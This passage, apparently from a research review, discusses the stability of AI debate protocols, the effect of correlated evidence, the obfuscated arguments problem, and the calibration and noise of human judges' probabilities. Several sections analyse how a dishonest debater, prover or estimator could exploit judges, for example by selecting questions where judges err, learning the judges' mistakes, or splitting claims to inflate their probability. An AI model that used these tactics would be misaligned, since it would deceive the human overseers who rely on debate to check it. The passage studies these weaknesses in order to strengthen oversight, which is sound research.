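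K and ρ can be close even when the risks from independent and correlated errors are far apart. Suppose 66 of 99 studies favour a drug, the conclusion goes with the majority, and each study's result is wrong with probability 0.1. Then K is about 2.8 and ρ is about 3.9. If the errors are independent, they overturn the majority only about 18 times in a million. K is as high as 2.8 because of much larger error probabilities, around a third per study. If the errors can be correlated, the worst case is that a random set of 17 of the 66 favourable studies is wrong together 39 percent of the time. This overturns the majority each time it happens, although each study is still wrong only one time in ten.

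That worst case is rather contrived, because it requires errors to come in groups just large enough to tip the vote. If one shared flaw made all 99 results wrong at once, the conclusion would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. Real studies might fail in such groups if, say, several laboratories used the same faulty test kit, but reaching 39 percent would take a lot of bad luck. A dishonest estimator can arrange the errors this way deliberately, because it chooses the joint distribution.

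Redundancy therefore affects ρ differently from K. In a chain of 100 necessary judgements, replacing each one with the majority of three independent answers cuts K from 100 to about 11 but raises ρ from 100 to 150. ρ rises because each majority adds a factor of 1.5 and the chain still needs all 100 links, so an honest prover can't make a long proof stable by having every step confirmed three times.

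Extra evidence did help in the preprint, where Theorem 8.3 turned any argument that people could check in full into a stable one. It did this by adding majority votes at every level, following John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Each original judgement needed many independent pieces of supporting evidence, and the number was multiplied by the size of the vote at each level, so five-way votes on ten levels would require 5^10, or about 9.8 million, pieces per judgement. Independence also mattered for safety, because without it the transformed argument might have a different answer from the original. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol couldn't check whether the evidence was independent.

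*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, examines what happens when errors in the evidence aren't independent. In its example, each piece of evidence still has error rate ε, but a shared blind spot makes all the pieces wrong at once with probability ε, so spot-checking single pieces reveals nothing unusual. With 101 pieces and an error rate of 0.1, the majority would almost never be wrong if the errors were independent, but with the blind spot it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding more evidence doesn't help.

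The post also bounds the damage using the correlation c between any two errors. By Cantelli's inequality, a majority over a very large amount of evidence is wrong with probability at most

v / (v + (1/2 − ε)²), where v = c · ε(1 − ε).

With an error rate of 0.1 and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for a single vote, but it doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. An auditor could estimate c from past debates and not rely on votes whose bound is too high. However, as the post notes, a patient adversary could first build up a clean record.

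The post's author, who doesn't work on debate, says nobody in the field had checked the argument. The basic example is right, but the post is wrong to present the shared blind spot as the worst case. Suppose that in almost 20 percent of cases a random set of 51 of the 101 pieces were wrong together. Each piece would still be wrong only 10 percent of the time, but the majority would be wrong almost 20 percent of the time, which is the limit that a ρ of about 2 implies.

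The attack is on Theorem 8.3, which the July 2026 version no longer contains. The new definition already counts errors that occur together, so correlated evidence can't invalidate a correctly calculated ρ. But with this change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer have a general method for making arguments stable. A designer who wants to use the lower, independent-error figures again would have to show that the evidence is independent, and the post explains why checking one item at a time can't show that.

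### Which real arguments are stable?

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors were going to change the title, but it is the same in the July 2026 version.

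Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. It might rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters could quickly find the faulty part of an argument if there were one, as they could for a proof that the primality test works but not for the search for factors. Such a protocol could accept long, delicate proofs without also accepting obfuscated ones. Stability can't distinguish the two, because it measures only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not how easily a debater could spot a false one.

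Irving agreed. He said experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and he hoped to see more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. His colleague Jacob Pfau, less ready to concede, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realised that it threatened only completeness or thought the estimator needed too many resources to be practical. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. If she is right, the protocol's value depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

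Another commenter asked for a claim that might lack such an argument. Barnes replied that, as she understood the definition, it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. That was a fair reading of the preprint, where ρ had to be below 1. The revision allows such a proof, but the number of debates required grows with the number of necessary steps. A proof with 20 necessary steps would need tens of debates, which a training run could easily accommodate, but one with a million steps would need about a million debates.

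She also said that stability trades off against compactness (the size of the argument), and that what matters is how quickly a debate reveals which side is dishonest. The quantity ρ^d expresses much the same idea. Irving added that the prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims. Otherwise, the prover could get around the stability requirement by using a standard algebraic technique to rewrite the problem so that a great many separate values all bear on the answer. The rewritten argument would have plenty of evidence, but the prover might be unable to work out those values.

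Software probably falls somewhere in between. A program is correct only if all its parts work, so arguing directly that it is correct takes a long chain of claims. In the preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an honest prover should instead provide good test coverage, so that doubt about any single test does little harm. The prover then claims that the program behaves well across many tests, rather than that every line is right. This is easier to defend but weaker, since a program can pass nearly all its tests and still contain a single serious bug.

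For other kinds of knowledge, there may be no short argument at all. Barnes mentioned Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a system learns to translate without seeing matched texts in the two languages. The evidence that a translation is right might be faint patterns across a huge amount of text, which would be hard to lay out as a few subclaims. She thought such cases might be relatively rare. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

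Pfau proposed a test of how often debaters can do this. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who couldn't see it would have to decide whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said he didn't know what independent evidence would look like here. That difficulty makes it a good test, because research advice often rests on the same sort of taste as judging which proof is natural.

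Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Many experiments test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow, and debaters have little chance to develop an obfuscated argument. In a smaller project, researchers could take arguments that experts have already written, mark the groups of subclaims that would overturn each conclusion, and calculate ρ directly.

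## Testing whether people's probabilities are accurate

An argument can be stable and still have a wrong conclusion if the judge is wrong often enough. A designer might hope that judges can say how sure they are. The designer can test whether these credences are accurate by asking people about claims whose truth is already known.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A credence can't be checked on its own. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, explain that if a probability is a degree of belief, there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. Researchers therefore look at many of a person's credences together. The person is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the claims they put at 0.9 are true.

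Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gives a probability that each answer is right.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 8.4 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 22.0 |

This judge is calibrated at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right are 0, 0.10 and 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each probability, and is 0.10 here.

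The Brier score is the average squared error,

(1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the stated probability and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here it is 22.0/100 = 0.22. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If u is the overall share right, the score equals

u(1 − u) + C − R.

C is the average squared gap between stated probability and share right, and R is the average squared gap between each row's share right and u. R is large when a judge can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In the table, u(1 − u) is 0.21, C is 0.013 and R is 0.003. Someone with the same answers who said 0.7 every time would score 0.21 and beat this judge, but their probabilities wouldn't show which answers to doubt. A better Brier score after a debate doesn't prove better calibration, because u(1 −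 u) shrinks as accuracy rises above one half.

### Making honesty pay

Some obvious payment schemes reward exaggeration. Suppose a designer pays judges in proportion to the probability they assigned to the correct answer. A judge with credence 0.7 in an answer who reports 0.7 expects a payment of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but reporting 1 raises the expected payment to 0.7.

Using the Brier score as a penalty fixes the problem. If the judge's credence is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

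q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The judge can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p = q. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if an honest report is the only best one. The logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano used for debaters is also strictly proper.

The formula also shows that small misreports barely raise the expected penalty. A judge with credence 0.75 who reports 0.9 adds 0.0225 to the expected penalty, while one who reports 0.76 adds only 0.0001. A proper rule therefore discourages large exaggerations but gives judges little reason to think hard about the second decimal place.

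Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, applied a logarithmic rule to human judges. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Answering 0.5 immediately scores −1. A judge who gives the correct answer 0.80 would have to reach about 0.83 to make up for the cost of one more round. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their score, and ranked them on a leaderboard. That is a practical arrangement, but a judge who cares only about coming first may prefer a gamble that lowers their expected score.

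Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also offered some participants a bonus, but did not base it on a proper scoring rule. These participants would receive £6 if an AI model that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus did not significantly affect accuracy or the probabilities people gave, and nobody's dialogues met the target.

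The judges' time costs more than scoring their answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) recruited 30 judges, trained them and kept 21. Collecting their 6,476 judgements then took over a thousand hours, or more than nine minutes each. Recchia and colleagues' 192 participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial and about seven minutes on each of four questions, at a cost of £18.16 per person.

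Scoring also requires known answers. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer, so a designer has to measure calibration on easier questions and hope that the result holds for the harder ones.

### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

In the classic experiments, people answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and say how likely their answer is to be right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, an early research report, states that when people say 0.9 on moderately difficult questions, they are typically right about 75 percent of the time.

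The size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported overconfidence on sets of questions where people got fewer than about 75 percent right, and underconfidence on easier sets, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Part of this effect needs no special psychological explanation. A person who can't tell a hard set from an easy one, and averages 0.75 confidence on both, will be overconfident on the hard set if they get 60 percent right and underconfident on the easy set if they get 90 percent right.

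Later critics argued that much of the overconfidence comes from how researchers choose questions. Suppose people judge which of two cities is larger by picking the one whose name they know better. Suppose also that this works for 80 percent of pairs, and that people give 0.8 as their probability of being right. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, they are perfectly calibrated. But an experimenter who likes surprising questions might keep all 20 pairs where the method fails and only 30 of the 80 where it works. People would then be right 60 percent of the time while still giving 0.8.

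This objection makes the laboratory results less worrying for everyday judgement but more worrying for debate, because debaters choose which questions reach the judge. A dishonest debater benefits from choosing questions where the judge's usual methods fail, so good calibration on a random sample of questions doesn't guarantee good calibration in a debate.

### Who is well calibrated

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who typically had several years of experience in giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* says the same of expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, and notes that all three groups get regular feedback. By contrast, overconfidence in laboratory experiments seems to persist despite rewards, clearer instructions and warnings.

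Feedback is a plausible explanation, but these groups have other advantages too. A weather forecaster answers the same kind of question every day, and nobody selects the days to make errors more likely. A debate judge may face a new subject each time, with one side trying to cause a mistake.

Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, and their judges were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, and their judges were underconfident. The two experiments also differed in their debaters and in how they selected judges, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback.

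### How confident debate judges were

Both experiments used the QuALITY reading questions. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short, verified quotes from it, but the judge couldn't read the story. Each experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy in 154 debates and 74 percent in 96 consultancies. The expected calibration error was 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy, so debate seems to have improved both accuracy and calibration. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because even perfectly calibrated judges would have a measured error of about 0.06 if they made 154 judgements spread evenly over five confidence levels.

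The improvement disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Accuracy was then 78 percent for debate and 80 percent for consultancy, with calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.17. The researchers attribute this mostly to weak debating, since GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as people did.

Khan and colleagues had better results with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument, and picked the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate and 78 percent with consultancy, and were better calibrated with debate. They were still too cautious. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges gave at least 75 percent confidence on 65 percent of the questions, and were right on 94 percent of those. Since their overall accuracy was 88 percent, they must have been right on about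 77 percent of the rest, where their confidence was below 75 percent.

Judges in these experiments had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

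The Brier score for the final judgements was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Higher accuracy explains only part of the difference. Subtracting u(1 − u) from each score leaves C − R, which was 0.021 with debate and 0.095 with consultancy, so confidence was also a better guide to correctness after debate than after consultancy. But 0.021 is above zero, so the judges in debates would have scored better by reporting 70 percent confidence every time.

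The scale may account for some of that. Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some gave ratings below 40, although someone who prefers one of two answers should think it at least 50 percent likely. These judges may have meant "not very sure" rather than a probability.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because 0 on its confidence scale meant "not at all confident". The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy brought no improvement. Across all the judgements that people made after a debate, including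 those from experiments with later group discussion, 61.3 percent were right. Among the judgements made with confidence of 85 or more, the figure was 75 percent.

The hard-easy effect fits these results surprisingly well.

| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | Too low |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | Too low below 90%, too high above |
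| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | Too high, especially above 80% |
| Carro and colleagues, pooled | 61% | Right 75% of the time at ratings of 85 or more |

The rows differ in more than accuracy. The judges in the lower two had prior beliefs and used scales that weren't clearly probability scales. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that debate judges are always too confident or always too cautious.

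Showing people arguments for both sides doesn't necessarily make their probabilities more accurate. Recchia and colleagues told participants that an AI model was usually right, and had half of them read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73 percent with the arguments, 69 percent without), but the Brier score was worse for participants who read the arguments (0.376, compared with 0.329).

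These scores are probably on a different scale from Rahman and colleagues'. Someone who was certain of every answer and right 73 percent of the time would score only 0.27 by the formula above. An older version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for both possible answers. This doubles every score and would explain such high numbers.

Participants who read both arguments may have scored worse because they were less willing to follow the model, rather than because they were overconfident. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. The model was right three quarters of the time, so following it less usually hurt their scores. When the model was wrong, they were more accurate than the others.

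### Persuasion and confidence in wrong answers

A persuasive expert can make people more certain of something false. In Rahman and colleagues' study, among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points with consultancy and by 9.9 points with debate, where the expert faced an opponent.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar effect when people talked with a model. After the conversation, participants multiplied their odds that the model's answer was correct by about 2.2 on average when it was wrong, compared with 4.5 when it was right. In their second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

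These results show that confidence in wrong answers can rise. To test whether better debaters make it rise further, an experiment would have to vary the debaters' skill and record how confident the misled judges are. Khan and colleagues varied skill and compared the judges' accuracy. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer. Human judges were also less accurate with either of two weaker debating models than with GPT-4-Turbo.

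Current systems are probably much more persuasive than the ones in most of these studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, across 18,978 conversations, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. This suggests that strict word limits, which several debate experiments already use, may protect judges. But the study measured persuasion rather than accuracy, and the AI had no equally skilled opponent to point out its errors.

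### What pooling adds

When Khan and colleagues combined several people's judgements on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. They couldn't say whether combining judgements corrected for careless judging or for weak arguments in particular debates.

Carro and colleagues found a smaller benefit on harder questions. With votes weighted by confidence, groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

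A more accurate group isn't necessarily a calibrated one. Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 0.5, and two calibrated judges with independent evidence each raise it to 0.8. Their combined evidence makes the odds 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, but the average of their probabilities is still 0.8. If they had relied on the same evidence, 0.8 would be right. A designer who wants a calibrated group probability therefore has to know how much the judges' evidence overlaps.

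### What the protocols need from people

Doubly-efficient debate needs debaters who can predict how often raters will say yes, but the raters themselves don't need to be calibrated. A designer can use the Brier score to test these predictions against raters' actual answers, even if nobody knows the truth.

The debate experiments did not test whether debaters can predict judges' answers, because the debaters were trying to persuade the judges instead. Proper scoring may also reward precision too weakly to produce the accuracy that the theorem requires. A forecast that is off by 0.01 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001, and the general theorem's tolerance is much tighter than 0.01.

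Calibration matters if a designer replaces yes/no answers with raters' own probabilities. A rater who says 0.9 about claims that are true 75 percent of the time is off by 0.15. Even with K = 1, this error could raise the probability of a wrong yes from 1/3 to 0.48. The designer could correct this by treating every 0.9 as 0.75, but that would make the probabilities less accurate for judges like Khan and colleagues', who were already too cautious. The correction would also stop working if debaters learned to pick questions on which raters are unusually overconfident.

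In prover-estimator debate, the judge's final answer counts as the truth, so accuracy matters more than calibration. Suppose the estimator correctly gives the last subclaim a probability of 0.99, but the judge is right 88 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The judge then says yes about 87 percent of the time, so a prover that bets against the subclaim gains about 0.12 on average. That is more than seven times the 1/64 guaranteed to an honest prover in the earlier example. The estimator could protect itself by predicting the judge's answer instead of the truth, but training would then reward both the prover and the estimator for knowing the judge's mistakes.

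A protocol's guarantee can take such mistakes into account. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person carries out checks on an AI system's claims. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and whoever uses the protocol has to supply limits for both. These are error rates rather than credences, so a designer could estimate them without asking anyone how sure they are.

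Confidence can still help decide which verdicts to discard, as long as judges are more confident when they are more likely to be right. But this may mean discarding many verdicts. Carro and colleagues had to drop 72 percent of them to reach 75 percent accuracy.

Some debates need a very confident judge, such as Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, which often required at least 99 percent confidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who gave 95 percent or more were right only 88 percent of the time, even with skilled human debaters. Testing whether judges who say 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time, rather than 96, would take around 300 judgements at that level of confidence, about twice the total number of human debates in that experiment.

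## Testing whether people's probabilities are steady

A calibration test in which the judge answers each question once can't show whether the judge would give the same probability again. If a judge puts a claim at 0.9 on Monday and 0.7 on Thursday without learning anything in between, the result of a protocol that relies on that probability would depend partly on when the judge was asked.

Unsteady answers scatter, and their average can also be off. A designer can reduce the scatter by averaging, but collecting more answers doesn't correct an error in the average. Psychologists have built models that connect the scatter to this error.

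### Two models of a noisy judge

In the model that Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, call probability theory plus noise, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting remembered episodes that contain it. Each episode carries a mark, yes or no, and the person misreads each mark with probability d. If p is the probability the person would give without any misreading, the average estimate is

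p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Suppose 90 of 100 remembered episodes contain the event and d is 0.1. On average, the person misreads nine of the 90 as no and one of the other ten as yes, and so counts 82. A 0.9 therefore comes out as 0.82, a 0.1 as 0.18, and a 0.5 stays where it is. The misreadings are random, but they pull the average toward one half because there are more marks to misread on the larger side. (The model says nothing about whether p itself is right.)

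Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same pull without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N instances, finds that S of them contain the event, and reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β).

The number β stands for the person's prior expectations, and has the same effect as adding β imaginary instances to each side. This is sensible when N is small. Someone who has tried a thing once and succeeded shouldn't conclude that success is certain, and with β = 1 they would report 2/3. The average report is

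N/(N + 2β) · p + β/(N + 2β),

which matches the noise formula exactly if d = β/(N + 2β). Eight instances with β = 1 give a d of 0.1.

If the model is taken literally, a person with eight instances and β = 1 can never report more than 0.9, even if all eight contain the event. They would need 98 instances to report 0.99, the confidence often required in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. People do sometimes report 99 or 100 percent, and Zhu and colleagues allow that people may reach some answers by reasoning instead of sampling.

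Both models can also explain conjunction errors, in which people rate "icy and frosty" as more likely than "icy" alone. Suppose the noise-free probabilities are 0.09 for "icy and frosty" and 0.1 for "icy". With d = 0.1, the average reports are 0.172 and 0.18, so close that random variation will put them in the wrong order almost half the time. In Costello and Watts' two experiments on the weather, people made this error in 49 and 46 percent of cases.

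But random ordering can't produce this error more than half the time. To explain higher rates, later versions of the noise model assume that people misread combined events more often. The Bayesian sampler instead assumes that people bring fewer instances to mind when they have to check two things. If they bring only four to mind for "icy and frosty", the average reported probability rises to 0.227, above the 0.18 for "icy", so even averages over many answers are in the wrong order.

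### Telling the models apart

The two models predict the same average reports for simple events, so Zhu and colleagues looked at conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Suppose ice and frost each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.09, so that 90 percent of icy days are frosty. With d = 0.1, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average report of 0.82, the same as for any other probability of 0.9. The noise model predicts about 0.46 because, out of 100 days, a person would correctly read nine of the ten icy days as icy but would also misread nine of the 90 ice-free days as icy, and hardly any of the misread days had frost.

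Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students 40 questions about English weather, each three times. The questions concerned two pairs of events that nearly always go together, one rare (icy and frosty) and one common (normal and typical). The researchers combined the answers into sums and products that should equal zero. For four of these, the noise model predicted an average of zero for both pairs, while the Bayesian sampler predicted positive values for the rare pair and negative values for the common pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 students, compared with 18 for the noise model.

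The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with 84 students and less closely related events, where those averages didn't distinguish between the models. The noise model did better on individual answers there when the fit allowed more than about 20 mental instances. Zhu and colleagues also concede that a modified noise model, in which people recall only icy days and then count the frosty ones, would predict the same averages as their own model.

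Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found a better test in the scatter of repeated answers. If μ is a person's average report and the person draws N instances, the variance of the reports is

μ(1 − μ)/N

in the noise model, where misreading happens before the count. In the Bayesian sampler, the adjustment comes after the count and shrinks the scatter too, so the variance is

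[μ(1 − μ) − d(1 − d)]/N.

The table applies these formulas to eight instances and a d of 0.1.

| Probability without noise | Average report | Standard deviation, noise model | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 17.7 points | 14.1 points |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 13.6 points | 8.5 points |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 11.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 0.90 | 10.6 points | 0 |

Sundh and colleagues applied the method to old and new data, and the results favoured the Bayesian sampler with a small number of instances. If the Bayesian sampler is right, a person who is certain of a claim could report 0.9 every time. This is worrying for a debate designer because the answers would be perfectly steady but still off by 0.1.

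Later models still use sampling but don't assume that each recollection is independent of the last. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to model choices, confidence and response times as well as probabilities.

### How far answers move

*Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020) points out that theories of this kind usually take the amount of random variation as given. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* calls the variation between repeated answers substantial, even when people have received no new information.

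Costello and Watts' data give a rough figure in percentage points. They asked 83 people for the probabilities of pairs of weather events, such as cloudy and cold, and calculated

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

for each person and pair. This is zero for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, whatever they believe about the weather. The 996 results averaged only 0.66 points, but their standard deviation was 27.1. If the four answers have independent errors of equal size, each error has a standard deviation of half that, or about 14 points. Two answers by the same person to the same question would then differ by about 15 points on average.

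That estimate is indirect, because people answered each question only once. It may also be too high, because it counts any fixed inconsistency as random variation. But it is close to what the Bayesian sampler predicts for eight instances and probabilities near one half.

Costello and Watts discuss a 2009 experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, in which people judged twice how likely it was that various countries, alone and in combinations, had populations above the median. The averages of each person's two answers contained more conjunction errors than the single answers did. Nilsson and colleagues thought that people combine probabilities by the wrong rule, and that noise hides some of the resulting errors. Costello and Watts attribute the increase to rounding. The response scale forced answers into steps of ten points, so many single answers were tied, and averaging broke the ties, sometimes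 in the wrong direction. When Costello and Watts simulated the experiment, they found errors in 16 percent of single answers and 19 percent of averages. On either account, averaging doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities.

People can give an event a much higher total probability when it is described in parts. In Costello and Watts' second experiment, 66 people gave probabilities for events such as "cold", "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy". The last two should add up to the first, but their sum was 26.5 percentage points too high on average. The excess was between 22.5 and 26.2 points in three similar comparisons, and splitting an event into three parts added 48.7 points. In the noise model, splitting an event into n parts adds (n − 1)d, so these results imply a noise rate d of about 0.25. At that rate, the model predicts that people would report an underlying probability of 0.9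 as 0.70 on average.

If raters gave probabilities for subclaims, a debater could exploit this by dividing a weak claim into two exclusive cases, which would raise its total by 25 points without adding evidence. According to *The samplr package*, people also give an event a lower probability when the question names unlikely examples of it than when it names likely ones.

Other changes of wording have less effect. In both of Costello and Watts' experiments, half of the people answered questions about probability, and the other half said on how many of 100 days an event would occur. In the first experiment, the two groups made errors at similar rates. The wording matters more in Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. More than 80 percent of people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", but only 20 to 40 percent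 made this error when asked how many women like Linda fit each description. These figures are shares of people, not shifts in a stated probability. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) found that people were about equally consistent whether they saw statements in a list or grouped as explicit inferences.

In experiments on beliefs about random samples, the economist Daniel Benjamin found that the answer categories on offer had a large and systematic effect on the probability people gave an outcome. A designer should therefore fix the categories before the debate and not let either side choose them.

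About 55 percent of the answers in Costello and Watts' experiments were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, and rounding to the nearest ten by at most 5. When answers scatter by 14 points, rounding changes their average little, because some round up and others down. Rounding matters more for a steady judge. Someone whose unrounded answers would range evenly from 65 to 70, but who always says 70, looks perfectly consistent and is 2.5 points too high on average.

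The basic Bayesian sampler predicts that question order makes no difference, while models based on the mathematics of quantum theory predict that it does. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* still treats the two approaches as rivals, but Zhu and colleagues expect a more realistic sampler to produce order effects too, because people may reuse earlier recollections.

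### What a pull of 0.08 does to a debate

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 falls by 0.08. This value of d is optimistic, since the weather experiments suggest 0.25. The effect on a conclusion depends on the plan.

In the chain of 100 judgements that are all certain to be yes, lowering every probability by 0.08 cuts the probability of a yes conclusion from 1 to 0.92^100, or about 0.0002. The model lowers each probability by more, from 1 to 0.9, because its pull is largest at the extremes. The probability of a yes conclusion is then 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

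The majority vote of 101 judgements at 0.75 barely changes, since even a shift of 0.1 has little effect on it. A pull toward one half can't move a probability past one half, so it never changes which answer a majority vote is more likely to give, but it does make close votes less reliable. With d = 0.25, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and the chance of a yes majority falls from 0.98 to 0.84.

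The shift of 0.08 is 48 times the tolerance of 1/600 that doubly-efficient debate needs at K = 1. To keep the shift in a probability of 0.9 within that tolerance, d would have to be below about 1/480. In the Bayesian sampler with β = 1, this would take 478 mental instances per question.

The pull matters to that protocol only if a designer replaces its yes/no polls with stated probabilities. A prover that had learned how raters respond could then forecast 0.82 and pass the poll, but the debate would draw its answers with probability 0.82 rather than 0.9, and so would no longer simulate the intended computation.

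### Averaging and rescaling

Averaging estimates reduces random error but not bias. The figures below assume independent random errors with a standard deviation of 14 points and a bias of 8 points.

| Answers averaged | Random error | Pull | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 points | 8 points | 16.1 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 8 points | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 8 points | 8.1 points |
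| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 8 points | 8.0 points |

After ten answers, most of the remaining error is pull. Asking one person repeatedly may also remove less scatter than the table suggests. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the noise in human judgement has more extreme values than a normal distribution, and that errors made close together in time are correlated. If the errors in a person's repeated answers have a correlation of 0.2, no number of repetitions brings the random error below 14 × √0.2, or 6.3 points.

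If the formula for the average holds and d is known, the designer can undo the pull. An average report r corresponds to

p = (r − d) / (1 − 2d),

so with d = 0.1, an average of 0.82 becomes 0.9 again. The correction is meant for averages. Applied to a single report of 0.95, it gives 1.06, which isn't a probability. It also enlarges whatever scatter is left, by a factor of 1.25 at d = 0.1 and 2 at d = 0.25.

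The value of d has to be accurate as well. If the true value is 0.1 but the designer uses 0.08, the correction turns 0.82 into 0.88 instead of 0.9. To recover the 0.9 to within 1/600, the designer would need to know d to within about 0.0017. The same d may not suit all claims, since both models predict a stronger pull toward the middle for combined events. It also won't suit all people, because some exaggerate toward 0 and 1, and correcting them for a pull toward the middle would make their probabilities worse.

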